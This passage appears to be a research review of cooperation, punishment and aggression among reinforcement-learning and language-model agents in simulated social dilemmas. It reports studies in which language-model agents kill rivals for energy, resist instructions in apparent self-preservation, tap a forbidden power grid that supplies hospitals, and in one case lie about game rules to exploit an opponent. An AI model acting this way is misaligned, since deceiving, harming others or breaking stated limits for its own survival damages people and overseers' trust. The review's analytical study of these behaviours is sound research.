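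Without punishment, about 47% of players cooperated. When punishers lost few points per punishment, cooperation rose smoothly as the penalty increased. When they lost more, nearly everyone defected until the penalty reached a threshold, and then cooperation jumped to a high level. When punishers lost 0.4 points per punishment, cooperation died out at a penalty of 0.62 but took over at 0.63.

Weak, expensive punishment was therefore worse than none. Players could choose whether to cooperate but not whether to punish, and cooperating meant they might have to pay for punishments. At a cost of 0.4, a cooperator surrounded by four defectors paid an average of 0.32 points per round for punishments. Players learned to avoid this expense by defecting.

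Near the threshold, the outcome also depended on chance and history. With a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.525, small clusters of cooperators sometimes grew to dominate the grid and sometimes disappeared under identical settings. When Zhao and colleagues slowly raised the cost and then lowered it again, the level of cooperation at a given cost depended on whether the cost was rising or falling. A group that stops cooperating because the cost of punishment is too high may therefore fail to recover when the cost returns to its earlier level.

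This is the most detailed evidence on the cost of punishing, but it concerns cooperation. Cooperators punished with a fixed probability, so the experiment can't show whether agents would choose to punish less if punishing cost more. It also has no equivalent of an attack for gain, since only cooperators could punish, and they could punish only defectors.

### Paid fines among people

People sometimes pay to punish even when a purely selfish player wouldn't. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 165 participants in groups of five. Hughes and colleagues cite it as an example of the kind of setting their games resemble. Participants moved around a shared grid in real time and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. As in the commons game, tokens grew back faster where more remained. Each four-minute period began with 210 tokens,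 and a group that harvested carefully could collect up to 665.

Each group played six periods. In three, participants could neither communicate nor fine each other. In the other three, they could exchange text messages before the period, pay 1 token to fine another participant 2 tokens, or do both. Groups that began without either option emptied the grid within about 90 seconds.

Communication increased the harvest by an estimated 92 tokens per period. Fines increased it by an estimated 4 tokens, with a standard error of 22, so there is no clear evidence that they helped. The paper also reports that earnings fell significantly when fines became available after three periods without them. The tokens that fines destroyed can explain only a little of this fall, because participants who couldn't communicate issued about three fines per period and each fine destroyed 3 tokens.

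The researchers suggest that participants often couldn't tell whether a fine was for how much they had taken, where they had taken it or how fast they were moving. People slowed down after being fined if their group had talked beforehand, but those who hadn't been able to communicate behaved no differently from anyone else after a fine.

Participants still fined each other when it cost 1 token, but they issued no fines in half of the periods when they could have. Many who couldn't communicate said they were reluctant to fine others because they feared retaliation. In their groups, about 13% of fines led the target to fine the sender in return, compared with 9% in groups that could communicate. Retaliation adds a cost that the rules don't set directly, and it may deter people more than the 1-token price.

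Fines could also do lasting damage. Groups with both communication and fines harvested less after losing both options, while groups that had only communicated kept most of their gains. Among the groups that had both, the decline occurred in those that had used fines, which suggests that punishment weakened their agreements. But groups with weaker agreements may also have had more reason to punish.

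### Paid sanctions among language models

Language models have also had trouble using costly punishment well. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one it contributed, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

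In one version, players could pay to punish each other after seeing the contributions. People playing the same game cooperate more when they have this option, but Teo reports that the models did not, and that they punished contributors. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to more capable ones.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let language-model agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the first group received a separate allowance for sanctions, and each unit of reward or punishment cost 1 token. An agent that never punished anyone kept the whole allowance, so the game had the same second-order free-rider problem as Scheme 1. According to the paper's full title, reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games.

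Among people, then, fines that players pay to impose can help in a simple game with clear contributions, but help less when players have to guess what they did wrong. The language models in Teo's study played the simpler kind of game, so confusion about the reason for a fine is a less likely explanation for their failure. Punishing contributors would discourage cooperation even if every target knew why it had lost tokens.

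### What a charge suppresses first

If agents lose some reward every time they use the beam, they will probably stop punishing before they stop attacking for gain, because an attacker keeps what it wins while a punisher usually shares the benefit with the rest of its group. Suppose that tagging a rival brings an attacker 4 apples, and that punishing a free-rider brings 4 apples to a group of five, divided equally. If each use of the beam took away 3 apples, the attacker would still gain 1. The punisher receives only 0.8 of an apple, so losing 1 apple per use would be enough to make punishment not worthwhile.

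Scheme 1 confirms the second half of this argument, since agents wouldn't punish a defector when doing so meant losing 3 points. The evidence for the first half is weaker. Agents stopped firing when it carried a heavy penalty, but nobody appears to have measured how many attacks for gain remain when the penalty is smaller.

Vinitsky and colleagues instead made the penalty for attacking depend on the target. Each agent used a public record of who had zapped whom to learn to predict whether the group would disapprove of another agent's behaviour. It received a reward bonus for zapping an agent that the group would disapprove of and a penalty for zapping any other agent. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus.

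The researchers also tried setting both the penalty and the bonus to 0.9 points, slightly less than the value of an apple. An agent could still profit from zapping a well-behaved rival if that won it one more apple. Groups earned a little less than with the standard settings, though still more than ordinary agents. This fits the idea that a penalty has to exceed what an attack can win. But the bonus changed too, and the researchers didn't report how many zaps were attacks for gain.

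What such a system rewards depends on the behaviour it learns from. Early in training, agents may mostly zap rivals for a berry. If the agents learn to treat this as the group's standard, the bonus will reward them for attacking to get berries. Some groups in the berry game also settled on planting blue berries, although every agent preferred either red or green, and punished agents that planted any other colour.

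In the commons game, more agents tagged than was best for the group, so a moderate penalty for tagging might increase the harvest. A penalty high enough to stop all tagging would probably bring back the overharvesting that occurred without the beam. Researchers could test this by training groups under a range of penalties and recording whether each tagged agent had been overharvesting.

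## How much of the aggression comes from the way agents are trained?

The way agents learn strongly affects whether they cooperate, even when the game and its payoffs stay the same. The effect of learning method on attacks is less clear because most of the relevant studies use games in which agents can't attack.

To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to keep the game and its rewards fixed, change the learning method and see whether conflict changes. Three papers do this. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares ordinary learners with learners that anticipate how a rival will learn. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tests a simpler rule of the same kind in several games, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applies that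 rule to language models. A fourth paper, *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024), comes close, because in one experiment the agents play the same game from different starting points.

Many other comparisons can't isolate the effect of training because they also change what the agents are rewarded for. Hughes and colleagues did this when they made agents averse to inequality. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, all agents pursue one group objective, and a parameter shifts it from the group's total reward towards the reward of its worst-off member. If such agents fight less, their new goal may be the reason.

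### Exposure to attacks during training

When agents tag each other by accident early in Gathering, the attacker may learn the benefit of time alone, and the victim may learn that a rival in view is dangerous. But random firing isn't enough to produce aggression, since agents in the commons game learned to stop firing while apples were plentiful.

Training alongside deliberate attackers can have a lasting effect on how readily agents attack. The quick-to-fire agents in *Melting Pot 2.0* earned points only from apples, as usual, but they had trained with others that received a bonus for firing.

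Some of the aggression is a reasonable response to other agents, since an agent surrounded by attackers has a good reason to shoot first. But the agents' policies stay fixed when they later meet new partners, so they may keep firing even when those partners don't attack. The description of these agents doesn't include firing rates, so the size of training's effect is unknown.

Exploration also affects whether agents discover cooperation. Sandholm and Crites showed in 1996 that two Q-learning agents, which learn in the same basic way as the 2017 agents, can end up defecting in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Duque and colleagues, Bertrand and colleagues showed in 2023 that Q-learning agents that began with optimistic estimates and trained against themselves found a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which repeats the last move if it went well and switches if it didn't. Barfuss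 and Meylahn's finding about exploration and learning rates also supports the conclusion that the incentives of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma don't determine the outcome alone.

### Agents that don't foresee retaliation

An independent learner adjusts its policy as if its rival's policy were fixed. The Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1 shows why this leads to defection. If an agent without memory cooperates with probability p and its rival with probability q, the agent's average score is:

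V = 1 − p + 3q

Raising p by 0.1 lowers the agent's own score by 0.1, whatever the rival does. An independent learner therefore keeps lowering p, as does its rival, and each ends up with 1 point per round when it could have had 3.

Memory lets an agent play tit-for-tat, a better strategy in which it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rival that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player earns a discounted total of 300 points, while one that always defects earns 103. The rival therefore has a strong incentive to learn to cooperate.

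An independent learner has trouble discovering this. If its rival currently always defects, it loses 1 point in the first round by switching to tit-for-tat and gains nothing afterwards. It gains only once the rival changes its policy in response, and an independent learner doesn't take that change into account.

Foerster and colleagues designed a learning rule called LOLA to correct this. At each update, a LOLA agent estimates how its rival will next adjust its policy. It then changes its own policy to maximise the reward it would get after that adjustment. The agent still pursues only its own reward, but it accounts for how its behaviour affects what the rival learns. This approach is now called opponent shaping.

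The researchers trained 50 pairs of ordinary learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The ordinary learners ended up defecting and scored about −2 per round on average (the payoffs in this version are negative). The LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and scored higher. Both kinds of agent could base their next move on the previous round, so memory alone wasn't enough to produce cooperation. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), self-interested agents can reach socially optimal outcomes in this game "with the appropriate learning rule".

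Agents may still need memory. In the formula for agents without memory, p and q contribute to the score separately, so one agent's behaviour doesn't affect whether the other gains by cooperating, and anticipating the rival's next update would make no difference. Changing the learning rule of the 2017 Gathering agents without giving them memory might therefore have had little effect.

LOLA agents also learned to cooperate in a grid game, where each agent acts over many steps. The usual grid game for testing such methods is the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins. In the version that Duque and colleagues used, an agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 3 points. Taking such a coin is closer to an attack than defecting in a game defined by a table of payoffs, although the agent taking it gains a point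 immediately. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) identifies what it calls a fundamental problem with the Coin Game, so results from the game deserve less weight.

### Is opponent shaping a hidden change of goal?

LOLA needs too much computation for very large networks. Duque and colleagues therefore developed advantage alignment, which changes only one quantity in a standard learning algorithm. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. In advantage alignment for two agents, the quantity A* takes its place:

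A* = A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × A₂

Here A₁ is the agent's own advantage, A₂ is its rival's, γ is the discount factor and β is a weight the researchers choose. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its rival, and βγ is 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, A* is +1.5, so training makes this generous action more likely. If they add up to −2, A* is −2.5, and the action becomes less likely. The agent learns to help its rival when things have been going better than expected for the agent, and to stop when they have been going worse.

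Duque and colleagues derive this rule from the agent's own reward, assuming that the rival tends to choose actions that benefit itself. The rule could still be seen as changing the agent's goal as well as its learning method, because it rewards the agent for its rival's success. But Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term disappears at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Advantage alignment therefore leaves mutual defection stable in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas sharing all rewards equally would not.

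I think the objection still has some merit because researchers choose β by hand, and a high value can produce agents that greedier ones easily exploit. The rule also uses information about the other agent's rewards during training, which the 2017 agents didn't have.

### Settling for less in a stag hunt

Agents can also miss a better outcome when nobody is tempted to exploit anyone. In a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, because neither player gains by switching alone. Yasir and colleagues studied which of the two outcomes agents learn on a five-by-five grid with two agents, a stag and two plants. If the agents reach the stag's square together, each gets 25 points. An agent that reaches a plant gets 2, and one that meets the stag alone loses 1. An episode ends once both agents have received a reward.

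The researchers made eight versions of the game by varying whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag followed the nearest agent or moved at random. They trained agents five times in each version, for 4 million steps per run. In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, their combined reward rarely exceeded the 4 points that two agents get from plants. A joint hunt earns them 50.

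Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity, by which they mean randomness in the game, leads agents to the worse outcome, but the number of random features doesn't predict the result well. The stag moved at random in all three versions where hunting failed, and in one of those nothing else was random. Yet agents learned to hunt in a version where both the stag's movement and its starting place were random.

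By the usual definition, hunting is the risk-dominant choice in this game, because against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage, it brings 12 points on average and foraging brings 2. An agent trying to maximize its average score should hunt whenever its partner has more than about a 12% chance of joining in. The researchers, however, describe foraging as "risk-dominant", meaning the safer choice.

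A better explanation may be that hunting earns little early in training. A partner that is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares has a 4% chance of being on the stag's square. An agent that steps onto the stag would earn 0.04 × 25 − 0.96 × 1 = 0.04 points on average, far less than the 2 points from a plant. By the time the agents could coordinate a hunt, they may already have learned to go for plants. The calculation is rough, but it shows how a strong incentive to cooperate can have little effect on agents that haven't yet learned to coordinate.

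Agents can fail this way without being selfish. When Yasir and colleagues trained a single program to control both agents and maximise their combined reward, it did poorly in the same three versions. Longer training didn't help either. Agents still foraged after 48 million steps, even with tuned settings that included a bonus for exploration.

Changing the agents' early training did help. The researchers first removed the reward for foraging and made agents lose half a point per step, so that they learned to hunt. They then restored the original rules and trained the agents for another 2 million steps. The agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more than they could by foraging. In one version, two of these agents earned about 15 points each, compared with 2 for agents trained from scratch. The game, payoffs and algorithm were by then the same for both groups, so the difference came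 from the earlier training.

The same reasoning can apply to attacks on a rich map. In the illustrative model of Gathering at L = 1.0, an agent does better by staying peaceful only if its rival is more than 60% likely to be peaceful too. Agents that learned early on to fight could therefore keep fighting even though both would gain from peace.

### Newer algorithms with selfish and shared rewards

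The selfish outcomes seen with deep Q-networks in 2017 also occur with PPO, a newer algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps. Guo and colleagues used PPO to train agents in the nine games of *SocialJax*. Agents that learned independently from their own rewards did badly in most games, and their average return in Clean Up was zero.

The researchers then changed how much each agent's reward depended on what the others earned. These are the mean returns in four of the games:

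| Game | Only own reward | Another agent's reward counts half | All rewards count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Harvest, walled rooms | 71 | 311 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |

The large gains show that the newer algorithm can learn much better behaviour when the incentives favour it. But this comparison changes the incentives and keeps the algorithm the same, so it doesn't show that training caused the selfish results.

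Clean Up is an exception, where the results do point to a problem with training. When agents weight all rewards equally, none of them gains by leaving the cleaning to others at the group's expense. But the group earned only about half as much as when agents gave another agent's reward half the weight of their own. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents have trouble working out which of their own actions produced a reward that everyone receives. An agent that does nothing useful still receives reward when others clean.

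Guo and colleagues also compared agents that all used one network with agents that each had their own, and the two kinds learned in essentially the same way. But none of the benchmark's measures of cooperation counts attacks, even in the Harvest games, where agents can zap each other. In Harvest, cooperation is measured by the number of apples left on the map, which could be high because agents held back or because they kept each other away.

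### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models start training with habits learned from human text, so they might be less likely to learn to defect. Piche and colleagues tested this with open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained each model by reinforcement learning against itself in three two-player games, rewarding each player only for its own score.

One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the moves labelled A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise it. All the models began with higher scores than mutual defection gives, then drifted towards defection during training. In the other two games, players divided items that they valued differently. Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy play would before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy strategies. Training therefore made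 cooperative models greedier in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the other games some models weren't cooperative to begin with.

The temptation in one of these games was surprisingly small. In Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then each propose how many of ten coins to take. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and the players take turns having the higher value on average. If their proposals add up to more than ten, they get coins in proportion to what they asked for. The rules imply these average scores per round for a player that either asks for coins only when it values them more (cooperating) or always asks for all ten (defecting):

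| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 25 |
| Defect | 52.5 | 27.5 |

A player gains only 2.5 points by defecting, whatever the other does, but each loses 22.5 points if both defect rather than cooperate. Ordinary training still led models to defect, with an average score of 27.5. They accurately reported to each other how much they valued the coins, then asked for all of them. Independent learning can evidently lead both players to lose many points even when each has little to gain by defecting.

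Training against a fixed opponent produced more active exploitation. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to gain at the larger one's expense. It sometimes lied about the rules to persuade its opponent that it valued the coins more, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock. The researchers saw a similar pattern against GPT-5 nano but ran that experiment only once.

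To test the effect of the learning rule, they trained Qwen models with advantage alignment and then removed one part of the method at a time, with three runs for each version. The table gives the average rewards:

| Game | Full method | Without the term for the other player | Without earlier versions as opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.96 | 1.00 | 2.84 |
| Dividing items without messages | 111.4 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
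| Trust-and-Split | 41.3 | 29.0 | 42.1 |

Removing the term for the other player made every run greedy, although the games and payoffs were the same. This is the clearest evidence that the learning rule can determine whether agents cooperate. In the second game, models also became greedy when they trained only against their current selves, without earlier versions as opponents.

The full method wasn't reliable either, because two of its eight main runs ended in greedy play. It also didn't make the models generous to everyone. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 points against cooperative partners, who earned 37.1. However, when another model trained against a fixed model of this kind, it learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer earned more points.

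### From defection to attacks

These studies mostly measure defection, which in their games means choosing a particular move or asking for too much. None of the language models could remove its opponent from the game. In Gathering, an agent has to aim its attack and benefits only later, so a learning rule that reduces greed might affect attacks differently.

One experiment suggests that it can. Duque and colleagues trained seven agents in a Harvest game where they could zap each other, and changed only β, the weight on the other agents' advantages:

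- At β = 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as possible.
- At β = 1, agents guarded bushes. They zapped others that approached and ate the apples inside with moderate restraint.
- At β = 2, most agents moved around fixed routes and left some apples on each bush, so the bushes survived.

As agents took more account of others, they first turned to armed guarding, then to a more peaceful arrangement. The guards harvested more carefully than the greedy agents, so a study that measured defection only by overharvesting would rate them as more cooperative and miss their use of force.

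The rotating agents earned the most as a group but did poorly when greedy outsiders joined them. The guards did best in those tests, averaging 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0. No other method in the comparison scored above 0.94. Using force may have helped the guards keep outsiders away from their bushes.

The evidence about attacks is limited. The researchers describe what the agents did but don't report how often they fired, and the example they show for each value of β is the best of ten runs. The greedy agents may also have zapped each other. The experiment shows that training can change how agents use an attack even when the game stays the same, but we can't tell from it how much training changes the number of attacks.

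Researchers could measure this in Gathering by giving the agents memory, keeping the apple supply and time-out fixed, and counting successful tags by independent learners and by agents trained with opponent shaping. They could also start some independent learners with policies that are peaceful but can already dodge. The language models' drift into defection suggests that these learners wouldn't stay peaceful on a poor map, where an agent gains by attacking a peaceful rival. The stag hunt results suggest that they might stay peaceful on a rich map, where the only reason to fight is fear of attack.

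## Do language-model agents attack when resources are scarce?

Some language-model agents attack when resources are scarce, but many don't, and there is little evidence that scarcity causes the attacks. Behaviour has varied more between models than between scarce and plentiful resources, and adding a few words to a prompt has sometimes affected it more than a large change in supply.

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, chooses from a list of actions, and repeats this as the situation changes. None of the models in this section were trained on the game they played, unlike those of Piche and colleagues. A model that attacks on its first move can't have learned from playing the game that attacking brings rewards, the way agents in Gathering did. It may have inferred from the rules that an attack would help, or it may be continuing the prompt with a pattern common in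 stories about starving rivals. Its behaviour reflects its earlier training, the wording of the prompt and the actions on the list.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents competing for food. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. A food source gives 50, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can give energy to others nearby, or "attack and kill" them to take their energy. The prompt gives these rules but no goal, not even survival.

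To test behaviour under extreme scarcity, the researchers placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated the trials with one sentence added to the prompt, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
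| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but it was almost certainly six for each model and prompt. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the figures for sharing are also consistent with six trials. With the game prompt, for instance, GPT-4.1-mini shared energy 2.83 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 6.94, which are the values that result if it shared 17 times in one trial and never in the other five.

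GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials, and each Gemini model attacked in three of six. With so few trials, even an observed rate of zero is uncertain. A model that attacks in 39% of trials in the long run would have about a one in twenty chance of making no attacks in six trials.

The rates also can't be compared with the aggressiveness score in Gathering, because they count trials and the score counts shots per step. An agent with 20 units of energy can live for about 20 steps, so two agents may make around 40 decisions between them. If a trial counts as soon as either agent attacks, a 4 or 5% chance of attacking at each decision would produce an attack in about five of six trials. The chance probably wasn't constant, since one agent wrote just before attacking that its energy was critical.

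Agents in these trials give up nothing to attack. The prompt lists no energy loss for attacking, and the reply has separate lines for moving and attacking, so an agent can do both in the same step. In Gathering, by contrast, an agent has to spend time aiming.

An agent that stays put lasts about 20 steps, or about 40 if it kills its neighbour at the start and takes all its energy. The two agents' combined lifetime is about 40 steps either way, so attacking only transfers time from one to the other. In the notation for social dilemmas, R is 20, T is 40 and S is 0. The situation fails one of the conditions for a dilemma, that 2R be greater than T + S, because both equal 40. Staying peaceful therefore doesn't increase the agents' joint payoff the way cooperation does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

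The two-agent experiment had no matching trials with food, so it can't show that scarcity caused the attacks. The closest comparison is a longer simulation in the same paper, with up to 60 agents and food that reappears. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked there too, although GPT-4o did so only occasionally and shared a lot. These models can therefore attack even when there is some food. A total lack of food may make attacks more likely, but comparing the two settings doesn't isolate its effect, because they also differ in the number of agents, the length of the simulation and the chance to reproduce.

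### Were larger models more aggressive?

Masumori and Ikegami write that aggression appeared only in larger models and that larger models were more aggressive. Their table gives little support for these claims, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although each was the larger of the two models tested from its series or company.

The eight models form four such pairs. GPT-4o attacked and GPT-4o-mini didn't, as the claim predicts. In the other three pairs, both models had the same attack rate under the default prompt, 50% for the Gemini models and zero for the GPT-4.1 and Claude models. The paper doesn't give the models' sizes, so we can't compare them more precisely. A model's developer seems to predict attacks at least as well as its size does.

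The paper's explanation for the attacks is that language models absorb survival habits from human writing. A further experiment tested this by telling agents to fetch treasure within 20 steps. In one version the route was safe, and in the other agents had to cross a poison area that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them.

Attacking for energy and refusing to cross poison look more like separate habits of particular models than the result of a single survival instinct. If one general drive to survive explained both, the models that killed for energy should also have refused to cross the poison. GPT-4o fits this pattern, since it obeyed the instruction to cross in every safe trial but in only a third of the poisonous ones. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials without food, yet crossed the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to cross in two thirds of trials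 but never attacked, and it usually gave energy away when both agents were starving.

### What one sentence changed

The sentence about a game reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five trials in six to one in six. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its aggression under the default prompt may therefore reflect a real survival instinct and not strategic play. It is at least as plausible that its behaviour depended on what kind of situation the text seemed to describe, rather than on a survival instinct. The rules, the energy and the consequences of an attack were the same under both prompts, so a model that was trying to stay alive had the same reason to attack under both.

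Six trials are too few to be sure that the sentence had any effect. If it had none, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as GPT-4o's, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often under both prompts. According to the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking when the prompt mentioned a game, but the paper's text describes the reverse.

The researchers also tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and reported similar tendencies without giving rates. However, all three versions offer violence as an option. At every step, the reply form has a line for naming a target, and the agent is instructed to describe its thoughts and feelings. The agents are also told in the prompt that killing a neighbour brings energy, so they don't have to discover this themselves.

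### Varying the supply

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *SURVIVAL AT ANY COST?*, compared scarcity with plenty directly, but in a game where agents can't attack each other and can only harm people outside the game. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, losing 1 unit of power per turn. They can draw on a small shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid, which gives 10 units each time. Agents are told in the prompt that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, that using it is a major ethical violation, and that their primary goal is to survive.

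An agent needs 12.5 units to last the whole game. Under low supply, each agent starts with 10 and the battery holds 10, so all four survive if each draws 2.5. Agents start with 15 units under medium supply and 30 under high supply, so in both conditions they could survive without taking any more.

The researchers ran each of 11 models ten times per condition. These are the average numbers of times the four agents tapped the grid in one game, out of 52 turns between them:

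| Model | Low supply | Medium supply | High supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 34.3 | 24.7 |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 30.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 27.6 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 21.0 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8 | 9.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
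| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Some models did more harm when resources were scarce. The researchers found that five of the 11 models changed their behaviour significantly with supply. These were the top four in the table and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, whose change was small, from never tapping the grid to tapping it about once per game. The other six behaved much the same in all three conditions.

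But need can't explain most of what the heaviest users did. With high supply, o4-mini agents started with more than twice the power they needed and still spent about half of their turns tapping the grid. (The paper's introduction gives 36 taps as the maximum under abundance, but that figure comes from the low-supply condition. The highest average under abundance was 26.6.)

The increase in grid tapping came mainly before agents needed more power. Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid 9.6 more times per game when supply fell from high to medium, although its agents still had enough to survive, and only 1.7 more when supply fell from medium to low and they ran short. More than half of the increase for o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B also came between high and medium supply, and DeepSeek-R1 tapped the grid most under medium supply.

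These models may have reacted to a number that looked low without working out whether it was enough. In one log, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent on turn 5 of 13 called its 16 units "dangerously low" and decided to tap the grid, although 16 units would have lasted to the end.

When supply was low, agents from models that avoided the grid often died because they failed to share the battery. On average, 45% of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents and 40% of Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B agents survived. An agent could draw up to 5 units in a turn, so two agents taking the maximum could empty the battery before the others got anything. Agents that harmed no one outside the game could still take power that another agent needed to survive.

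### Guilt as a price

Mohammadi and Yavari also changed what the agents read. In one version, they added instructions to the prompt saying that an agent feels strong guilt when it taps the grid and satisfaction when it gives or receives power. In another, the agents received a message about guilt only after tapping the grid, and a similar message about satisfaction after cooperating. The table gives the average number of taps per game:

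| Model and supply | Original prompt | Feelings described in advance | Messages after acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, low | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, high | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, low | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, high | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

None of these wordings limited what the agents could do. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, describing guilt in advance reduced harm more than twice as much as raising supply from low to high did. For Qwen under low supply, the two changes had about the same effect.

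With low supply, the messages were much more effective than the instructions for Qwen, but there was almost no difference for Gemini. With high supply, the instructions worked better for both models. The paper nonetheless presents the messages as much more effective.

Some agents that read about guilt in advance treated it as something they could relieve later. One Gemini agent planned to tap the grid and then give power to another agent to relieve its guilt. This resembles deciding whether an attack is worth a fine, except that the only penalty was a description of a feeling. It doesn't show how a trained agent in Gathering would respond to a real penalty.

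### Agents instructed to be selfish

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied the supply of resources in a simulation where agents could kill each other. The agents are hunter-gatherers in a world described in text. They lose health over time and regain it by collecting plants or hunting animals. They can also fight each other, or steal health by robbing each other. Like tagging in Gathering, fighting harms the target but gives the attacker nothing directly, so the attacker can benefit only indirectly, such as by having one less competitor. Robbing and fighting both use somewhat more of the attacker's health than other actions do.

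The researchers gave each agent one of four moral types through its prompt: selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents care about their families, reciprocal agents care about those who return their concern, and universal agents care about everyone. Each simulation started with two agents of each type, all running on GPT-5-mini. The researchers ran eight simulations with plentiful resources and four with scarce ones.

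Zhou and colleagues saw a small number of killings when resources were scarce. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that a competitor who would never help or share was a threat to their lives. Kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones for a similar reason. These attacks were pre-emptive, and in the terms used for social dilemmas, their motive was closer to fear than to greed. The agents could see each other's moral types, so they knew whom to distrust before anyone misbehaved.

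It is hard to say how much scarcity contributed to the killing. The paper describes killing as rare, and its main text doesn't give the number of attacks in either condition. Selfish agents survived to the end in a quarter of the runs under both conditions, while kin-focused agents went from surviving in six of eight runs to none of four when resources were scarce. Aggression also occurred outside the scarce setting. When the researchers hid the agents' moral types, selfish agents soon revealed themselves through aggressive behaviour and died out in all four runs.

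The prompts also limit what we can learn about GPT-5-mini from the attacks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents were following instructions, and say that the results of interest concern which types survive. GPT-5 inferred each agent's type from its behaviour with about 89% accuracy, so the agents mostly behaved as their assigned types would. The experiment shows whom a model attacks when it plays a selfish character in a hard environment, but not how often it would attack without that role.

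### Crimes in a simulated town

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, a May 2026 post by the start-up Emergence AI, reports the largest numbers of attacks. The company compared five simulated towns, each with ten agents, over 15 days. Four towns ran on a single model each, and the fifth ran on a mixture. Agents can talk, vote, write blogs and do research, but they can also punch, steal and burn down buildings. They need credits to recharge their energy, and they die if it runs out. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe the same experiment in more detail in *Emergence World*.

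| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | Crimes as a share of actions | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 5.3% | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 4.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0 |
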